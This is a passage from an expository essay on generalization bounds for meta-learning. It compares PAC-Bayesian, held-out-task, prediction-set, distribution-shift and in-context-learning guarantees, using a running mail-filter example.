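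The two predictors of reply times from the beginning differ in how their risk varies across users. The predictor that uses only the user's own 20 reply times has a risk of 1.05 for every user. The pooled predictor has an average risk of about 2.00, but its risk is 1 for a user with a typical mean reply time and 5 for a user whose mean is two standard deviations away. A bound on $R(U)$ gives no information about this variation.

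### A certificate for one task

Once user 501 has marked some messages, the provider can apply a single-task PAC-Bayesian bound to them, with the learned prior as $P$. Maurer's theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the sample. The provider learned this prior from the first 500 users, before user 501 marked any messages. The probability in the theorem is only over the new user's messages, so the prior counts as fixed.

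Suppose the user has marked $m=100$ messages, the randomized filter gets 5% of them wrong, and its divergence from the learned prior is 5. With $\delta=0.05$, Maurer's theorem bounds this user's risk by

$$0.05+\sqrt{\frac{5+\log(2\sqrt{100}/0.05)}{200}}\approx0.28 .$$

With a badly placed prior and a divergence of 50, the same formula gives 0.58. The sharper form of the theorem, with $d(q\Vert p)$, lowers the 0.28 to 0.22. (Zakerinia and Lampert print that form with $2m$ in the denominator where Maurer has $m$. This appears to be a misprint, and it would make the certificate too small.)

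This certificate needs no assumption about the environment. If user 501 has nothing in common with the first 500, the posterior has to move far from the prior, and the bound becomes large but stays valid. The bound also has no environment-level term, because the provider no longer has to predict who comes next.

However, the provider has to wait for the new user's data, and a few messages are not enough. With 20 messages, no training errors and a divergence of zero, even the sharper form gives a bound of 0.23. Each certificate can also fail with probability $\delta$, so among 500 new users, an average of up to 25 may have a wrong one. For all 500 to hold together with probability 0.95, the provider has to use $\delta/500$ for each, which raises the 0.28 bound to 0.34.

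*Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) builds the meta-learner around such certificates. An encoder compresses a task's data into a short vector $v$, and a decoder turns $v$ into the weights of a classifier. The prior and posterior are normal distributions over the short vector, centred at zero and at $v$ respectively, so the divergence is $\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$. In a toy problem with points in the plane, one task's vector is $(0.97,-0.27)$, which gives a divergence of 0.51 however many weights the classifier has. With 100 examples and no errors, the certified error is 0.063. The decoder can be arbitrarily complex because it was trained on other tasks.

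In a second design, a network picks a few of the new task's examples and a decoder builds the classifier from those alone. The remaining examples serve as a test set, but the bound must account for every selection the network could have made. If the network picks 3 of 100 examples and the classifier makes no mistakes on the other 97, the certified error is 0.14. This is a weaker guarantee than 0.063, but it covers a single deterministic classifier.

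Leblanc and colleagues tested both designs on tasks that required telling one MNIST digit, or one class of CIFAR-100 photographs, from another. Older PAC-Bayesian methods had competitive test errors, but their certificates were uninformative because each task's classifier had to move far from the shared prior. Most of the new designs had informative certificates. On tasks that differed only in some swapped pixels, the new designs again had the best certificates, but their errors were close to those of a network that does not use the new task's data.

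The provider could also hold out part of the new user's messages and test the filter on them. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with PAC-Bayesian bounds in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using artificial classification tasks with roughly 30 to 60 examples. They used meta-learning to choose the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayesian bound, aiming to make the certificates as small as possible. The results were competitive with the Chernoff bound, a common formula for test sets, but the exact binomial calculation for test sets was still tighter.

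For the user with 100 messages, suppose the provider holds out 50 and the filter misclassifies 2 of them. The binomial calculation then certifies an error of at most 0.12 and the Chernoff bound 0.145, compared with 0.22 for the PAC-Bayesian bound, but the filter has learned from only 50 messages. The advantage of holding out data disappears when there are fewer messages. With 20 messages, holding out 10 and finding no errors certifies an error of at most 0.26. A PAC-Bayesian bound on all 20, with no errors and a divergence of 1, certifies 0.27 for a filter that has learned from twice as many messages.

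### Testing on held-out tasks

For the average risk, the plain alternative to both families is to keep $k$ users out of meta-training. The provider learns $U$ from the others, trains the base learner on $m$ messages from each held-out user, and measures the error on further messages from the same user. The $k$ results are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have mean $R(U)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $R(U)$ exceeds their average by at most

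$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2k}} ,$$

which is 0.17 for $k=50$ and $\delta=0.05$. If the average is 0.05, the Chernoff bound certifies a risk of 0.16 instead of 0.22.

This margin contains no divergence, so it is the same for a choice among eight vectors as for a network with a billion weights. It also covers deterministic learners. By contrast, the environment term in the bound of Zakerinia and colleagues is 0.25 for 50 training tasks even if the meta-learner has learned nothing from them. It is fairer to compare the margin with a bound that uses all 500 users. The table shows how many of them the provider would have to hold out to get a margin equal to that bound's environment term.

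| Divergence $D(\rho\Vert\pi)$ | Environment term with 500 users | Held-out users for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 158 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 55 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 14 |

The PAC-Bayesian bound also adds a task term, so the real break-even points are lower. For a neural network, whose divergence is usually in the hundreds or more, a few held-out users give a better certificate than the theorem. The theorem is competitive when the meta-learner has few options. For example, when it chooses among eight candidate vectors with split data, Maurer's theorem gives a margin of 0.094 from the training users, and the provider would have to hold out 169 users to match it.

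Holding out a given number of users raises the loss more when there are fewer users to begin with. In the reply-time example, estimating the overall average from $n$ users adds $1.05/n$ to the pooled predictor's loss. Holding out 50 of 500 users raises this term from 0.0021 to 0.0023, which hardly matters, but holding out 50 of 60 raises it from 0.018 to 0.105.

Reusing the held-out users also loosens the bound. If the provider compares 1,000 versions of its meta-learner on the same 50 users and picks the best, it has to divide $\delta$ by 1,000, which raises the margin from 0.17 to 0.31. Retraining on all 500 users after the test will probably improve $U$, but strictly speaking the certificate covers only the version the provider tested.

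Held-out tasks can also support a guarantee for a chosen share of new tasks, which falls between a guarantee for the average task and one for a particular task. *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) considers predictors that return a set of labels. The filter scores each verdict and returns every verdict whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$, so it may label a doubtful message both "junk" and "not junk". With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration tasks, for a share of at least $1-\alpha$ of new tasks, the set contains the right label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

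The algorithm first finds, for each calibration user, the highest threshold that is safe for that user with confidence $1-\alpha/2$. It then sets $\tau$ low enough that, with confidence $1-\delta$, at least a fraction $1-\alpha/2$ of future users would have a safe threshold above it. For $\varepsilon=\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this takes at least 59 calibration users with 29 calibration messages each, in addition to the messages used to adapt the filter. A new user then needs only the adaptation messages. However, there is no way to tell whether a given user is among the 10% for whom the threshold may be unsafe. A threshold low enough for difficult users also produces more double verdicts for everyone.

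### A different environment

All these guarantees for new users, except the certificate from the user's own data, assume that new users come from the same environment as the old ones. Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, drop this assumption. Their example is a health app that learns from one population and then serves another. Let $R'(U)$ be the new-task risk in the new environment, and let $P_S$ and $P'_S$ be the distributions of one task's data set in the old and the new environment. If all training tasks come from the old environment, their bound in expectation is

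$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[R'(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2\big(D(P_S\Vert P'_S)+I(U;S_i)\big)}+\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\mathcal T'}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sqrt{2\sigma_\mu^2\,I_\mu(W;Z_j)}\Big] .$$

The mutual information usually falls as the provider collects more data, but the divergence $D(P_S\Vert P'_S)$ does not, so the bound levels off at a positive value.

Suppose business customers make up 10% of the old users and 50% of those in a new market, and a user's messages reveal which kind they are. The divergence is then 0.37, and the shift adds 0.43 to the bound on the gap, however many users the provider has. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.40, because the shift replaces only 40% of the users. A filter that gets 5% of messages wrong for private users and 20% for business customers goes from an error of 6.5% to 12.5%, a change of 0.06.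 The bound covers even the worst filter, because the divergence does not depend on how the filter performs on either kind of user.

The high-probability bound of Jose and colleagues contains log-likelihood ratios for the tasks the provider has actually seen. With old-environment tasks only, its environment term becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{\mathcal T(\mu_i)}{\mathcal T'(\mu_i)}+D(\mathcal Q\Vert\mathcal P)+\log\frac2\delta\Big)} ,$$

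where $\mathcal T'$ is the new environment. If 50 of the 500 users are business customers, the sum over users is 184, the other two terms add about 6 when the provider chooses among eight vectors, and the whole expression is 0.44. The sum grows in proportion to $n$, so dividing by $n$ does not remove it. The usual advantage of a PAC-Bayesian bound is also lost, since the provider can compute the ratios only if it knows how likely each of its tasks is in both environments. A third bound, for a single draw of $U$, contains the same ratios.

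Jose and colleagues also minimize a looser version of the high-probability bound to train a meta-learner. In that version the ratios form a constant the meta-learner cannot influence, so knowing the size of the shift would not change what it learns, but data from the new environment can. The designer can weight the old and new tasks differently, and the bound has no shift term for the new tasks. In their numerical example, the resulting meta-learner could outperform plain minimization of the weighted training loss when there were few tasks and few samples.

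Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves average bounds of the one-step kind:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(U)-R'(U)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{nm}\Big(I(U,W_{1:n};S_{1:n})+n\,D(P_S\Vert P'_S)\Big)} .$$

The factor $1/(nm)$ causes the same trouble as in the previous section. For a fixed filter the information is zero, and in the example with business customers the bound is 0.096 for 20 messages per user but 0.043 for 100. The average error differs by 0.06 between the environments for every $m$, which is more than the bound for 100 messages. (Liu subtracts the risk from the training loss, and exchanging the filter's two error rates makes this difference positive.) In the discussion, Liu replaces $D(P_S\Vert P'_S)/m$ with the divergence between single samples from a training task and a test task, which does not shrink as $m$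 grows. The replacement is exact only if each environment consists of one task.

Liu also considers training on a broad range of tasks and testing on a narrow part of that range. The bound sums over all training tasks but divides only by the number that resemble the target, so adding weakly related tasks may increase it. However, the bounded quantity only compares training losses on two data sets, so it does not cover the gap between training samples and fresh samples.

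In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions, and each task is a set of starting states, transition probabilities and rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, Liu's average bound on the gap in total reward contains the shift term $\sqrt{2D}/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ compares the tasks of the two environments. Liu splits $D$ into one part for the starting states and one for the transitions and rewards. The second part is the largest divergence for any state and action, multiplied by the number of steps. A designer can use this split to see where a shift comes from, but the shift term is large. For example, if the transitions differ by a divergence of 0.001, an episode has 100 steps, and $\gamma=0.9$, the shift term is 4.5, while the total reward lies between 0 and 10.

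Testing is again simpler for the mail provider, as long as the held-out users come from the new market. Testing on fifty such users gives the same margin of 0.17 as before, with no shift term.

### Every user or every message

When users mark different numbers of messages, the average risk can weight either every user or every message equally. Zakerinia and Lampert call the first version *task-centric* and the second *sample-centric*. The task-centric risk suits a provider that wants to satisfy every user, while the sample-centric risk suits one that wants as few wrong predictions as possible, assuming that users with more data now will also have more later.

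The risk can differ by a large factor depending on whether it is averaged over users or over messages. Suppose half the users mark 10 messages each and have an error of 20%, and the other half mark 990 each and have an error of 2%. The task-centric risk is 11%, but the error per message is 2.2%. A provider that reports only the error per message hides the fact that half its users have a poor filter.

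For new tasks, Zakerinia and Lampert multiply each task's loss by $m/m_{\max}$, where $m_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of samples. In the example this gives 1.1%, half the error per message, because the weights average about one half. Dividing by the average weight gives the error per message.

Their bounds for new tasks apply the $d(q\Vert p)$ form of Maurer's theorem twice, first to get from the training losses to the true risks on the observed tasks, and then to get from those risks to the risk over the environment. The number of tasks limits the second step in both versions, so weighting 500 users by their messages does not make them count as more than 500 tasks. Their experiments cover only the observed tasks. With a pretrained image network on unevenly split CIFAR-10 data, the best new bounds certify an error of 0.270 when every task counts equally and 0.262 when every sample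 does, compared with 0.307 and 0.300 for the older type. On CIFAR-100, where the training error is larger, all four bounds are close to 0.59.

### In-context learning

A language model can use a few worked examples in its prompt to answer a new question of the same kind, without any change to its weights. Theorists treat this *in-context learning* as meta-learning. The weights are the meta-parameter, pretraining is the meta-learner, each pretraining prompt is a task, and the examples in the prompt are its samples. The base learner is the model applied to the prompt.

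Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the squared-error risk into two parts. The *Bayes gap* is the distance between the model's answers and those of an ideal predictor that knows the environment and applies Bayes' rule to the examples. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty that remains for the ideal predictor, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it. For a simplified transformer with $q$ learned features, which averages over the examples, $n$ pretraining prompts with $m$ examples each give an expected Bayes gap of order

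$$q^{-2a/d}+\frac{q}{nm}+\frac1n ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $a$ measures the smoothness of the ideal predictor and $d$ is the number of input features plus one. The expectation runs over the pretraining prompts, so this is a bound on average. Longer prompts help the model to learn its features, but the term $1/n$ remains however long they are. In an experiment with a GPT-2 model on artificial regression problems, a curve with both data terms explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap. Curves in $n$ alone and $m$ alone explained 3% and 2%.

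The bound on the posterior variance is more specific to a particular task because it holds separately for each type of task, such as linear and nonlinear functions. With $k$ examples in the prompt, the posterior variance is at most the worst-case error of the best method for that type, plus an error from not yet having recognized the type. The second error falls exponentially in $k$, but it is multiplied by a factor that is larger for rare types. The factor is 99 for a type that makes up 1% of the pretraining prompts and 1 for a type that makes up half. The rarer type therefore needs about $9.2/D$ more examples to reach the same error, where $D$ is the average evidence per example against the wrong types. If $D=0.5$, that is 18 examples. The bound still averages over the functions within a type, and it applies to the ideal predictor, not the trained model.

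*Learning to Infer* (2026), which uses meta-learning for statistical inference, proves a bound on how much worse the trained network is than the best one. The bound holds with high probability over the training tasks and is of order $1/n$, up to complexity and confidence factors. The fast rate comes from a Bernstein condition, as in the work of Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif. Each network's loss is again an average over tasks.

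*Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) adds a term for imperfect optimization, meaning pretraining that stops short of the lowest training loss. More pretraining tasks make it easier to select a good procedure, but the model's only information about a new function comes from the examples in its prompt. Similarly, the only information specific to user 501 comes from the 20 marked messages.

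Some of these results also cover shifts in the prompts or tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki show that when the inputs in the prompts change, the Bayes gap changes by at most a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompts. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) gives a similar bound for tasks from a different environment, such as linear regression problems whose slopes follow a new distribution. The other terms in the bound stay the same. A Wasserstein distance can remain finite when the new environment contains none of the old tasks, but the log-likelihood ratios in the high-probability bound of Jose and colleagues would then be infinite. The divergence in their average bound compares data sets instead of tasks, so it is infinite only if the old environment can produce data sets that the new one cannot.

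Like Baxter's, the bounds in *Learning to Infer*, *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* and Wakayama and Suzuki's paper depend on how rich the class of networks is, so they are neither information-theoretic nor PAC-Bayesian. They describe how error falls with more pretraining and longer prompts. Certifying a deployed language model on a new kind of question would require testing it on such questions.

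### Explaining, training and certifying

The average bounds are better for explaining why a learner generalizes, because an explanation should hold for the algorithm and not only for the 500 users who happened to sign up. The noisy-training bounds are the most informative because they show which steps make the output depend on the data. Two-step bounds are safer for questions about the amount of data per task, because the one-step formulas can fall below the true gap.

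The PAC-Bayesian bounds are clearly the best choice for a training objective because the provider can compute and minimize them. The designer can also add terms to the formula, as *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* does with regularizers that are not part of its theorem.

I expect most providers with a few hundred tasks to do best by certifying the risk before use on held-out tasks. The PAC-Bayesian bound is preferable when tasks are too scarce to set aside and the meta-learner chooses among few options, though with very few tasks neither method gives a strong guarantee. The provider can also combine the methods by training on 450 users with a PAC-Bayesian objective and testing the result on the other 50. It can then issue each new user their own certificate once they have marked about a hundred messages.
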